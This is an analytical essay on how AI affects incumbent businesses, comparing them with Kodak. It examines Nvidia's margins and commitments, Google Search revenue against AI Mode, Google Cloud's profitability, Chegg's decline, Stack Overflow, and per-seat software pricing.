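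The largest cloud companies as a group are far above that threshold. They bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter to October 2026, just over half of Nvidia's revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to Nvidia's other data-centre customers rose by 195% to $47.5 billion. Given the growth of the whole data-centre business, this implies that sales to the large cloud companies rose by about 71%.

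That is slightly below the 80% increase in investment that the four biggest spenders planned for 2026. The two figures cover different periods and slightly different sets of companies, so the gap is too small to show that custom chips are replacing Nvidia's. If the gap widened for several quarters, that would be an early sign that Nvidia was losing share.

The expected fall in gross margin is harder to interpret. In November 2025 Kress said that costs were rising but that Nvidia was working to keep the margin in the mid-seventies (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). A year later Nvidia predicted a margin of 72–73% for the next financial year. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) attributes a change in Nvidia's pricing strategy to rising costs.

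A 10% price cut would lower a 75% gross margin to about 72%, and so would an 11% rise in the cost of making the product. But the price cut would reduce gross profit by 13%, while the higher cost would reduce it by less than 4%. To tell which has happened, an analyst needs to know what customers pay for a given amount of computing. Higher costs seem to be the main reason for the lower margin so far, but Kress did not rule out changing prices in response to competition.

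Nvidia can also make concessions that don't reduce its gross margin. By November 2026, it had given guarantees totaling $118 billion, some of them for neoclouds. A guarantee helps a customer borrow money to buy chips, and it costs Nvidia nothing unless the customer fails to pay. If guarantees grow faster than sales, demand may be weaker than the margin suggests.

Because Nvidia owns no chip factories, its costs should fall with its sales more easily than Kodak's did. But it has promised its suppliers a great deal of business, and secwatch.observer reports that these commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. The new total equals more than three years of Nvidia's production costs at the rate of the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia will use up the commitments much sooner if sales grow as it expects, but if customers switch to their own chips, it may have to pay for parts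 it cannot sell.

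## Google Search when AI answers the query

Google earns most of its profit from advertisements, especially those beside its search results, and it now puts AI answers on the same page. Kodak's customers had to buy a digital camera before they could stop buying film, but a Google user can switch between ordinary search and an AI answer with one click.

### How a search earns money

Advertisers bid in an auction to appear when somebody searches for, say, running shoes. They usually pay only when someone clicks on the advertisement. Search revenue therefore depends on four numbers:

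**revenue = queries × advertisements per query × clicks per advertisement × price per click**

Suppose people make 1,000 searches. Most have no commercial purpose, so Google shows only 200 advertisements. People click on 40 of them, and advertisers pay Google $1 per click, so Google receives $40, or 4 cents per search. The true average is probably similar, since Google's search revenue was $198 billion in 2024, and the company said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year.

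Google offers AI answers in two forms. AI Overviews are short summaries above the ordinary results. AI Mode is a separate page where users can ask follow-up questions. Google opened it to everyone in the United States in May 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*).

Queries in AI Mode are on average three times as long as those in an ordinary search engine, and one in five includes voice, images or documents, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings*, a summary of the October 2026 call with investors. Longer queries give advertisers more information about what people want, which could raise the price of a click.

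A good AI answer may leave the user no reason to click. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. These figures cover only unpaid links, and the searches that produce AI summaries probably differ from those that don't, so the study does not show that the summaries halved clicks on advertisements.

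AI answers also cost more to produce. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Morgan Stanley put the cost of an ordinary search at about a fifth of a cent, so an AI answer would have cost about 2 cents, half of the 4 cents the average search earns from advertising. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that Google had cut the cost of AI Overviews answers by more than 90% in 18 months. AI Mode's longer conversations must cost more than those answers, but losing the advertising revenue probably hurts Google more than paying for the extra computing.

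### What Alphabet reported in October 2026

The table shows year-over-year revenue growth for search and for Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI tools to businesses.

| Quarter | Search | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Third of 2025 | 15% | 34% |
| Fourth of 2025 | 17% | 48% |
| First of 2026 | 19% | 63% |
| Second of 2026 | 17% | 82% |
| Third of 2026 | 12% | 103% |

Google Search's revenue growth had been accelerating for a year (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration*), and AI seemed to be helping. On the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that people loved AI Mode and AI Overviews and were coming back to Search more.

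Search revenue reached $63.35 billion in the third quarter, and Pichai said that queries had grown at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But Alphabet's total revenue of $127.58 billion was slightly below the $127.97 billion that analysts expected, ABC News' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) reports. Advertising revenue also missed forecasts, according to Kitson's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). The shares fell 12.6% the next day, which Rijo calls their worst day since Alphabet's predecessor, Google, listed in 2004.

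On the call, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said exchange rates were the largest reason for the slowdown. He also said media companies had spent unusually heavily around the football World Cup in the second quarter, and that the European Union had ended a customs exemption for cheap parcels, which hurt some Asian retailers that advertise on Google.

He also named AI Mode. According to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call, management acknowledged that AI Mode queries were growing quickly and that each currently earned less. Google did not reveal how much less, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Management did not say that AI Mode was the main cause of the slowdown or had reduced search revenue.

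Alphabet reported in its third-quarter filing that clicks on advertisements rose 8% from a year earlier and the average price per click rose 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together these increases account for the 12% growth in revenue. Over the first nine months of 2026 the price also rose 4%, but clicks rose 11%, so clicks must have grown by 12% or 13% in the first half of the year.

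This doesn't fit well with Schindler's emphasis on exchange rates, which change the dollar price of a click but not the number of clicks. Both can be true if advertisers' bids rose faster in their own currencies and hid the exchange rates' effect on prices. Exchange rates still don't explain the slower growth in clicks. AI Mode is an obvious possible cause, and the World Cup and the parcel rules are other possible causes. The measure also includes clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store.

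Growth was also measured against a stronger year-earlier quarter. Over two years, the slowdown is quite mild. Search revenue grew by about 28% in the two years to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 30% in the two years to the second quarter.

### How queries can grow while revenue per query falls

Suppose an ordinary query earns 4 cents and an AI Mode query earns 1 cent. The table compares two ways total queries could grow by 20%.

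| Situation | Ordinary queries | AI Mode queries | Revenue | Revenue per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI Mode | 100 | 0 | $4.00 | 4.0 cents |
| All AI Mode queries are extra | 100 | 20 | $4.20 | 3.5 cents |
| A third of them replace ordinary queries | 90 | 30 | $3.90 | 3.25 cents |

Revenue per query falls in both the middle and last rows, but only the last involves cannibalization. In the middle row, Google would be better off than before, even though its average revenue per query is lower. A fall in the average therefore doesn't prove that AI Mode is hurting search.

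Here an AI Mode query earns a quarter as much as an ordinary one, so AI Mode adds revenue as long as fewer than a quarter of its queries replace ordinary ones. In general, revenue grows if the share of AI Mode queries that replace ordinary ones is smaller than the revenue from an AI Mode query divided by the revenue from an ordinary one.

Schindler told investors that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google. That is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that Google's search revenue will hold up. If 60% of AI Mode queries are incremental and 40% replace ordinary ones, the average AI Mode query has to earn at least 40% as much as the average ordinary query to keep revenue from falling. The required share is higher if people use AI Mode mainly for the searches that advertisers value most. Schindler described many of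 the queries as "upper funnel", meaning that people are still exploring what to buy, which suggests that these queries are worth less for now.

The share could also rise quickly if Google changed its main page. In September 2025 Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, posted that AI Mode would become the default. Two days later he said he had not meant that it would replace main Search.

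But people can also ask ChatGPT or Claude. If a user moves from ordinary search to AI Mode, Google loses 3 cents in this example. If the same user would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT, AI Mode saves Google 1 cent, so it can be worth offering even if AI as a whole reduces the profit from search.

### Google Cloud's path to profit

AI also brings Google revenue outside search. The table shows Google Cloud's results in billions of dollars. The annual figures are those first published in Alphabet's annual reports, and the figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from Alphabet (2025).

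| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.8 | −4.3 | −74% |
| 2020 | 13.1 | −5.6 | −43% |
| 2022 | 26.3 | −3.0 | −11% |
| 2023 | 33.1 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 2024 | 43.2 | 6.1 | 14% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 15.2 | 3.6 | 24% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 36% |

Google launched its first cloud service for programmers in 2008, but its cloud division did not make a yearly profit until 2023. The division lost about $20 billion from 2018 to 2022 alone, while it built data centres and hired salespeople ahead of demand, and Google paid for this with profits from search.

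An accounting change also helped Cloud become profitable. In 2023 Alphabet began to spread the cost of its servers over six years instead of four, which cut the whole company's costs that year by $3.9 billion. But this cannot explain why Cloud's quarterly profit rose by $7.5 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Cloud kept 48 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit.

Google Cloud's profit margin is now close to that of Google Services, the division that includes search, YouTube, subscriptions and devices. Services earned $39.2 billion on revenue of $96.3 billion, a margin of 40.7%. Cloud earns as much on about $1.12 of revenue as Services does on $1. Kodak's consumer digital business, by contrast, often lost money.

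Services' reported profit also grew, by 17%, but a $3.5 billion charge for a European fine had lowered the 2025 figure. Excluding that charge, profit grew about 6%. It grew about 9% if we also exclude a $1.0 billion charge for two newer fines that Rijo reports. Most of the underlying growth in Alphabet's profit therefore came from Cloud.

Cloud's extra $7.5 billion in profit could offset a fall of about 15% in search revenue if Google saved only its payments to partners, such as phone makers that use its search engine. Those payments are about 20 cents of each advertising dollar, so Google would lose 80 cents of profit for each dollar of lost revenue. If Google instead lost profit at Services' average margin, the extra Cloud profit could offset a fall of about $18 billion a quarter, or 29% of search revenue. That estimate is too optimistic, because most of the staff and data centres behind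 Search would remain.

Replacing all of Services' profit would take much longer. Cloud would have to earn three and a half times as much as it does now, on revenue of about $108 billion a quarter. If Services' profit stayed flat and Cloud kept its margin, Cloud would reach that level in less than two years at its current growth rate, or in nearly five years at 30% a year.

Some of Cloud's profit may prove less dependable than advertising profit. Irregular sales of Google's AI chips to outside customers contributed significantly to Cloud's growth, and Anthropic is one of its largest customers. Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026) shows Cloud's margin rising only from 35.6% in the second quarter to 36.2% in the third. Management expected pressure on the margin in the fourth quarter, when Google would rent more computing power from other companies to meet demand.

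The segment figures also leave out AI research that both divisions use. Alphabet reports this research separately, and it was the main reason for a $7.7 billion quarterly loss outside the operating divisions. If that whole loss were charged to Cloud, its margin would be 11%. That would overstate Cloud's share of the cost, since Search uses the same models, but the cost still lowers Alphabet's profit.

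### Why operating profit does not yet show the full cost

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital investments in the quarter, more than double the $24 billion it spent a year earlier. When a company buys a server, it pays at once but deducts the cost from its profits over the years it expects to use the machine, a practice called depreciation.

AlphaSense reports that about 65% of the spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If the same split applies to all $51.4 billion and the data centres last 20 years on average, depreciation is about $1.6 billion a quarter, so about 3% of the cost is deducted from profit in the first quarter of use.

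The rest of the depreciation comes later. If Alphabet spent the same amount every quarter for six years, depreciation on those purchases would rise to about $39 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the company's whole operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that would replace depreciation on older equipment, and revenue should grow too, but Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Its operating margin has already fallen during 2026, from 36.1% in the first quarter (Alphabet, 2026) to 34.0% in the second and 31.8% in the third.

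Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, shows the cost immediately. Alphabet's was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter and −$9.1 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure includes a one-off $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine, and Alphabet was also building up a stock of AI chips to sell. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said customers had already signed contracts for all of the chips.

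Alphabet is in no danger of running out of cash as Kodak did. It held $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, against long-term debt of $125 billion. It also raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares during the quarter, Kitson reports. A greater risk is its $924 billion in future purchase commitments, which equal about five years of operating cash flow at the current rate, although Alphabet can reduce some of them. A lasting fall in search profits would make them much harder to afford.

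### What happened with mobile advertising

On the October call, Pichai compared AI search to the move to mobile phones, when Google had also focused on user experience before advertising. That move had worried investors too. Google's shares dropped 8% on the day it reported that clicks in the third quarter of 2012 had risen about 33% from a year earlier while the average price per click had fallen about 15%. Mobile clicks were cheaper partly because people bought less on small screens and many shops' websites worked badly on phones.

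In 2013 Google changed its system so that advertisers managed desktop and mobile advertising together. In 2016 it began showing up to four advertisements above some search results. Advertising revenue from Google's own sites rose from $31.2 billion in 2012 to $63.8 billion in 2016, and the company's operating profit rose from $12.8 billion to $23.7 billion.

However, the average price per click mostly kept falling in those years, partly because Google included cheap YouTube advertisements in the average. Google earned more because the number of clicks grew faster than the price fell. A lower price per click therefore need not hurt an incumbent if clicks increase enough to offset it.

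It is uncertain whether people will keep clicking links when AI answers their queries. People searching on a phone still had to choose from a list of links, but someone using AI Mode may read the answer and leave. AI answers could therefore remove clicks that Google earns money from, much as digital cameras removed the need for film. However, Google can put advertisements into its answers, while Kodak could not sell film for digital cameras.

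### Temporary gap or early cannibalization

Google has only begun to add those ads. In the week it reported results, it extended them to ten more countries, and it is expanding ads within longer conversations in the United States. If AI Mode earns less mainly because few of its answers carry ads, the gap should narrow as Google adds more.

Pessimists think AI answers cannot hold as much advertising as the old results page. Forrester (2026) argues in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* that AI Mode's usage is growing faster than its revenue, and that all but one of the reasons Google gives for the slowdown in search revenue are temporary. Google also has less freedom to crowd its answers with ads than it had on phones, because dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot.

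AI agents may change the business again, because an agent that buys shoes for someone may never look at an advertisement. Google is preparing for this with a system that lets people buy directly from hundreds of thousands of brands, and Schindler mentioned advertising, subscriptions and payments as possible sources of income. None of these has yet been shown to earn as much as a click on a search ad.

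Results over the next year or two should favour one view or the other:

| Figure | If the gap is temporary | If AI answers are cannibalizing search |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in paid clicks | Recovers as Google adds advertisements to AI Mode | Keeps slowing while queries grow quickly |
| Search revenue, adjusted for exchange rates | Keeps growing | Falls below its level a year earlier |
| Revenue per AI Mode query | Approaches that of a comparable ordinary query | Stays low in countries where AI Mode already carries many advertisements |
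| Services' operating margin, excluding fines | Holds at about 41% or 42% | Falls for several quarters as answers cost more and earn less |

Search's growth rate for the fourth quarter of 2026 will be a poor test, because management expects exchange rates to hurt more than they did in the third quarter and the comparison is with a quarter in which search grew by 17%. Paid clicks will be more informative because exchange rates do not affect them directly. Revenue per AI Mode query would be better still, but Google does not publish it.

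## Software and information firms whose product AI can replace

Google can put advertisements into AI answers. A firm that sells answers has a harder problem, because its customers can get similar ones from a free chatbot.

### Chegg

Chegg, an American company, sells homework help to students by subscription. Its experts had built a large library of answered questions, and showing an old answer to another student cost almost nothing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so 2022 was Chegg's last year with little competition from AI.

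The table gives Chegg's results in millions of dollars. Adjusted EBITDA is roughly operating profit before depreciation, share-based pay and one-off costs. The 2022 figures come from Chegg, those for 2024 and 2025 from MetaTrader's *Chegg Q4 Earnings & Revenues Surpass Estimates, Stock Down*, and those for 2026 from EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026).

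| Period | Revenue | Adjusted EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 766.9 | 254.5 |
| 2024 | 617.6 | 149.7 |
| 2025 | 376.9 | 68.5 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 46.5 | 5.4 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | 38–40 | about 1 |

Even these profits are overstated, because adjusted EBITDA leaves out capital investments. Chegg planned to spend $80 million to $85 million on them in 2023, mostly on content. Gross margin has fallen too. Chegg expected 71% to 73% for 2023 and expects 46% to 48% for the last quarter of 2026.

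Chegg tried its own AI tools first, in late 2023 (Fortune, 2025). A later tool, Solution Scout, let students compare Chegg's answers with those of several AI models. In the second quarter of 2025, Chegg's monthly retention rate was up 1.17 percentage points, but it had 40% fewer subscribers than a year earlier (Chegg, 2025). Existing subscribers were staying, but too few new students found the site. Management mainly blamed Google's AI Overviews, which answered questions before students reached Chegg. A quarter earlier, Chegg had also complained about OpenAI and Anthropic offering students free access to their products.

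Chegg also licensed its questions and answers to technology companies that train AI models. This brought in $4 million in the first quarter of 2025 and about $7 million in the second. Total revenue in those six months was about $111 million lower than a year earlier. Without the licences it would have been about $122 million lower, so licensing made up for about 9% of the lost revenue. The first two deals covered less than 5% of the library, so most of it was still available to license. But while students used to pay every month, a company has little reason to pay again for an answer it has already used to train a model.

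Chegg's third idea was to teach languages and job skills, mostly through employers. In November 2025 it predicted double-digit growth there and planned to run homework help for the cash it generated. A year later, revenue from skills courses had fallen 6%, to $16.4 million a quarter, and homework help revenue had halved to $30.0 million.

The company survived by cutting costs. It laid off 22% of its staff in May 2025 and another 45% that October (Lutz, 2025, *Chegg’s CEO once said he’s the ‘poster child’ for AI shock*). Management planned to cut yearly costs from $536 million in 2024 to less than $250 million in 2026.

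AI did not cause all of this. Demand had surged during the pandemic, then fell as fewer students enrolled and those who did took fewer classes. Chegg reported that its adjusted EBITDA had already fallen from $265.9 million in 2021 to $254.5 million in 2022. About $33 million of its 2022 revenue came from textbooks, a business it was leaving anyway.

In February 2023 Chegg said that new subscriptions were growing again and forecast revenue of at least $745 million for the year, but it took in $716 million. College enrolment in the United States then rose for three years while Chegg's revenue fell faster and faster. Chegg sued Google in February 2025, so it has a reason to blame Google in particular. It is hard to divide the damage between Google's AI Overviews and chatbots, but the division makes no difference to Chegg's profit because both are AI.

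Of the cases so far, Chegg is the closest to Kodak. Its customers paid repeatedly for something they no longer need to buy. Its AI tools had to compete with free ones, so they earned even less than digital cameras did. Unlike Kodak, Chegg paid off its debt. It held $1.3 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2022, used much of it to repay lenders, and by September 2026 had $43.6 million left and no convertible notes outstanding. StockStory's *Chegg’s (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (2026) puts its stock market value at $74 million, so investors valued the business, apart from its cash, at about $31 million.

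### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Judging by the number of questions asked, AI has hurt it even more than it has hurt Chegg.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| Early 2014 | More than 200,000 |
| November 2022 | 108,563 |
| December 2025 | 3,862 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 |

The first and third figures come from Techzine Global's *Stack Overflow in freefall*, the second from TMS Outsource's *Stack Overflow Is Dead* and the last from PPC Land. Questions had fallen by almost half before ChatGPT existed. Techzine Global blames hostile moderators and a policy of accepting only a narrow set of "high-quality" questions, which put off newcomers. The archive must also have contributed, since a programmer who finds an old answer doesn't need to ask. But the further fall of almost 99% in less than four years is far too steep for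 these causes alone to explain.

In 2023 Stack Overflow's management predicted that AI would create more programmers, who would bring new questions to the site.

Stack Overflow's revenue has roughly doubled since ChatGPT appeared, to $115 million a year, Sherwood News reports. Its yearly loss shrank from $84 million to $22 million, partly because of mass layoffs. The company used to depend on advertisements but now earns most of its money from Stack Internal, which lets a company's staff search their employer's technical knowledge with an AI assistant. It also licenses its public archive to AI developers. Chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar assigned about 10% of the staff early on to work on the problem ChatGPT posed, according to The Verge's *Stack Overflow users don’t trust AI. They’re using it anyway*.

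Kodak's profit shrank even though people took more pictures, and Stack Overflow's revenue grew even though questions on the site almost disappeared, so usage was a poor guide to financial results in both cases. Stack Overflow had little legacy profit to lose because asking a question was free and the company was already losing money before it lost visitors to AI. Chegg charged a monthly fee for answers, so it lost that revenue when customers left.

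It is too early to call Stack Overflow a success. The company still loses money. With only 1,442 new questions a month, its archive will slowly go out of date, which should make it less valuable to the AI developers who license it.

Publishers face a similar trade. The owner of *People* magazine and the recipe site Allrecipes lost 26% of visits to its main websites as AI Overviews spread (*People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*, Rijo, 2026). Its digital advertising revenue fell 8%, but its licensing revenue rose 49% to $52.7 million, a gain of about $17 million. That gain covers the fall in advertising if advertising had been bringing in less than about $217 million. Licensing can therefore replace a modest loss, but Chegg's loss was much larger.

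### Subscriptions priced per user

Business software firms sell programs that companies use to keep accounts, track customers or edit documents. Most charge a monthly fee per user, or "seat". A company with 1,000 users at $50 a month pays $600,000 a year. The seller has already written the program, so each additional user adds only small computing, storage and support costs. Gross margins of 75% to 90% are normal.

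If AI lets 700 employees do the work of 1,000, the customer needs 300 fewer seats even if it keeps using the program. At an annual price of $600 a seat, the seller loses $180,000 a year and would have to raise the price of the remaining seats by 43% to recover it.

Losing seats reduces a software firm's profit by a larger percentage than its revenue. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100, direct costs of 20 and other costs of 60, for an operating profit of 20. If it loses 10% of its seats and its direct costs fall in proportion, its gross profit drops from 80 to 72. Its operating profit drops 40%, from 20 to 12, unless it also cuts spending on research and selling.

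A software firm can charge for the work its AI does instead of for each seat, but its profit may fall even if its revenue holds up. Suppose a customer has 100 people answering support requests and pays $100 a month for each seat, or $10,000 in total. The firm introduces an AI agent that handles 10,000 requests a month and charges 50 cents for each, and the customer then needs only 50 people.

| | Seats | AI agent | Total |
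|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue before | $10,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Revenue after | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Gross profit before, at 80% | $8,000 | 0 | $8,000 |
| Gross profit after, with the agent at 40% | $4,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |

The firm would have to charge 70 cents per request to keep its old gross profit, which it cannot do if a newcomer sells the same agent for 50 cents. It should still sell its own agent at 50 cents, because otherwise the newcomer gets the $2,000 and the firm loses the seats anyway.

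### How cheaply a rival can copy a program

Customers who keep their staff may still leave a software firm if somebody can write a cheap replacement for its product. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026) reported in October that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had appeared and were in a copyright gray area. The same article describes hobbyists using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, which used to take volunteer teams years.

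AI agents are unusually well suited to copying software, because they can run the original and the copy side by side and keep correcting the copy until the two match. Writing a new kind of program is harder for them, because there is no original to check it against.

The clones show that writing the code is no longer much of a barrier. Entry into software could become as easy as it was in digital cameras, where a newcomer could buy all the parts. But a company that pays for Microsoft Office gets more than code:

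- Security fixes arrive for years, and somebody answers the phone when a file won't open.
- Administrators can control who sees which document, and auditors accept the records.
- The program works with the customer's other software, and new employees already know how to use it.
- The customer has a clear right to use it, which a clone in a copyright gray area can't offer.

Free programs have competed with Microsoft and Adobe for decades. LibreOffice opens most Office documents and GIMP edits photographs, yet both firms have kept charging for their software. If those free, legal alternatives did so little damage, an unsupported clone is unlikely to do much more among large companies, though students, hobbyists and very small firms have less reason to pay for support.

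Specialized programs may be more vulnerable, because many never had a free competitor. A customer could have its own staff build a replacement with AI, and whether that saved money would depend on the cost of maintenance. Suppose the customer pays $600,000 a year and could build a replacement for $300,000. If maintenance costs $200,000 a year, the customer saves $900,000 over three years. If it costs $550,000 a year, the customer loses $150,000. A customer with the lower maintenance cost can demand a large discount without building the replacement. Nvidia's largest customers can similarly demand discounts by designing their own chips.

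### Falling shares and growing revenue

Investors sold shares in these firms without waiting for customers to leave. On 3 February 2026, after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude assistant do legal and other office work, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell by about 16%. Two days later the company reported that its revenue had grown 3% in 2025, or 7% excluding acquisitions, disposals and currency changes. studioalpha's *Incumbents Kill Startups. Sometimes* describes a similar episode in security software, in which shares in CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler fell after Anthropic announced an AI security tool, although the companies had not missed their earnings forecasts.

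Shares in ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT requests and other office tasks, fell about 10% on 29 January, the day after the company reported 21% growth in yearly revenue. The table covers ServiceNow and two other large software firms, using the last full fiscal year each had reported by early December 2026.

| Firm and fiscal year | Revenue | Growth | Gross margin | Operating margin | Renewals |
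|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, to November 2025 | $23.8 billion | 11% | 89% | 37% | Not published |
| ServiceNow, to December 2025 | $13.3 billion | 21% | 78% | 14% | 98% of contracts by value |
| Salesforce, to January 2026 | $41.5 billion | 10% | 78% | 20% | About 92% |

None of these firms had both falling sales and falling profit, as Kodak's film business did in 2004. But the table only covers years before the AI agents of 2026 arrived, so it is weak evidence about their effect.

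Contracts also delay the damage. If customers sign for three years and a third of the contracts end each year, a 30% cut in seats at renewal reduces the seller's revenue by only 10% in the first year. An analyst should therefore look at how many seats customers keep when they renew. A renewal rate can hide the loss if it counts a customer that renews with fewer seats as retained.

A share price reflects what investors expect a firm to earn over many years. If investors want a return of 10% a year and expect a firm to earn $10 a share every year, they will pay $100 for the share. If they come to expect $10 next year but a 5% fall every year after that, the price drops by a third, to about $67, even though the firm's profit has not yet fallen.

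Such expectations have been right about AI at least once and wrong at least once. Chegg's shares fell by about half in May 2023, when it said that students were turning to ChatGPT. Its revenue fell only 7% that year, but most of its profit disappeared over the next two years. Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because of DeepSeek were wrong. The falls in software shares are a reason to examine the firms' renewals closely, but they don't show whether customers will renew.

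### Why AI products have lower margins

A software seller's costs hardly change when another employee opens a spreadsheet, but accelerators in a data centre have to compute the answer to every question an employee asks an AI model. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, writes that a trained model can often serve millions of users "at minimal additional cost". That cost is small compared with the cost of training the model, but it can be large compared with the price of a subscription.

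Suppose a firm sells ordinary software for $30 per user a month and spends $5 of that on hosting and support, a gross margin of 83%. It then adds an AI assistant that costs it 2 cents per request. A user who makes 100 requests a month costs the firm another $2, which still leaves a margin of 77%. A user who runs agents and makes 2,000 requests costs another $40, so the firm loses $15 a month on that user. Because the heaviest users are the least profitable at a flat price, AI firms limit use or charge by the token.

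In early 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic expected a gross margin of about 40% for 2025 and that OpenAI's had been about 33%. The software firms in the table had margins of 78% to 89%. The comparison is rough because AI developers differ in how they count the computing used by free users. Gross margin also excludes the cost of training models, which is very large for both companies.

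A software firm that earns a gross margin of 80% on subscriptions and 40% on AI products needs $2 of AI revenue to replace the gross profit from each $1 of subscriptions it loses. If the firm buys access to a model, its margin on AI products may be lower than that of the model's developer. For example, if the developer spends $6 on computing and charges the firm $10, the developer's gross margin is 40%. If the firm then resells the result for $15, its gross margin is 33%.

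These margins can change quickly. Better chips and software reduce the cost of producing an answer, but competition lowers its price, and agents use far more computing than a single question. AI can also lower a software firm's other costs. Adobe spends about 18% of its revenue on research and development, so if AI halved that cost, its operating margin would rise by about nine percentage points. Adobe would keep that gain only if competitors whose development costs had also fallen did not force it to lower its prices.

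### Whether AI favours incumbents or newcomers

Jason Cohen, a software founder who writes the blog A Smart Bear, argues that AI favours incumbents. They already have data to train and test AI features, and skilled engineers who are happy to stay where they can reach huge numbers of customers. He also thinks there is no vast new "AI market" with room for everyone. Chatbots and tools for raising a website's search ranking, for example, sell into the same market as before, "now with stiffer competition". If he is right, AI adds sellers to many software markets without adding much revenue, which hurts margins for incumbents and newcomers alike.

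Incumbents can also win with an inferior product. In *AI*, Gil gives the example of Microsoft Teams, which came bundled with Office and beat the messaging service Slack. He estimates that a bundled product can win when it is only half as good as its competitor. But Gil, who invests in start-ups, doubts that data protects incumbents as well as it used to, because newer models learn so much from the open internet. Chegg's experience supports this doubt. The company owned a large library of expert answers, but students left for models that did well enough without most of it.

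Those who expect newcomers to do better than incumbents mostly rely on the replacement effect. Foundation Capital's *Incumbents vs. Startups* reports the view that incumbents may struggle to adopt AI without "cannibalizing profitable business models" or taking risks with their many existing users. Jones, an engineer at a start-up, calls AI the innovator's dilemma "writ-large". In *Autonomy and Innovation*, Thompson (2026) also expects incentives to limit incumbents and help start-ups in the long run. In the support software example, a newcomer gains $2,000 by selling the AI agent, while the incumbent ends up $2,000 worse off than before.

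Foundation Capital invests in start-ups, Jones works for one, and Cohen built his companies by selling software, so none of them is neutral. Their arguments also apply to different firms. Data and bundling help a firm like Salesforce, whose customers would have to move years of records if they left, but did little for Chegg, whose customers could leave at the end of the month and had nothing to move.

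A start-up that builds on an AI developer's models may also end up competing with that developer, as the makers of security software did in 2026. Foundation Capital's *When model providers eat everything* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic now sell finished agents directly to users.

Scott Anthony, who teaches strategy at Dartmouth College, doubts that AI developers themselves are safe. In *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth* (Anthony, 2025), he argues that newcomers such as Amazon and Netflix succeeded because they made money in a new way that incumbents found hard to copy. The leading AI labs, in his view, have business models that are "neither novel nor difficult" for Amazon, Microsoft or Google to follow. Unless that changes, he expects the labs to have "finite lives as standalone providers".

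Subscriptions and usage fees are not new, and a cloud company can adopt them without giving up much existing profit. The large cloud companies also earn money when the labs succeed, since Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips. But Anthony's argument is about who will eventually sell AI. It doesn't show that a firm whose product AI replaces is safe, because Chegg loses a student's subscription whether the free answer comes from OpenAI or Google.
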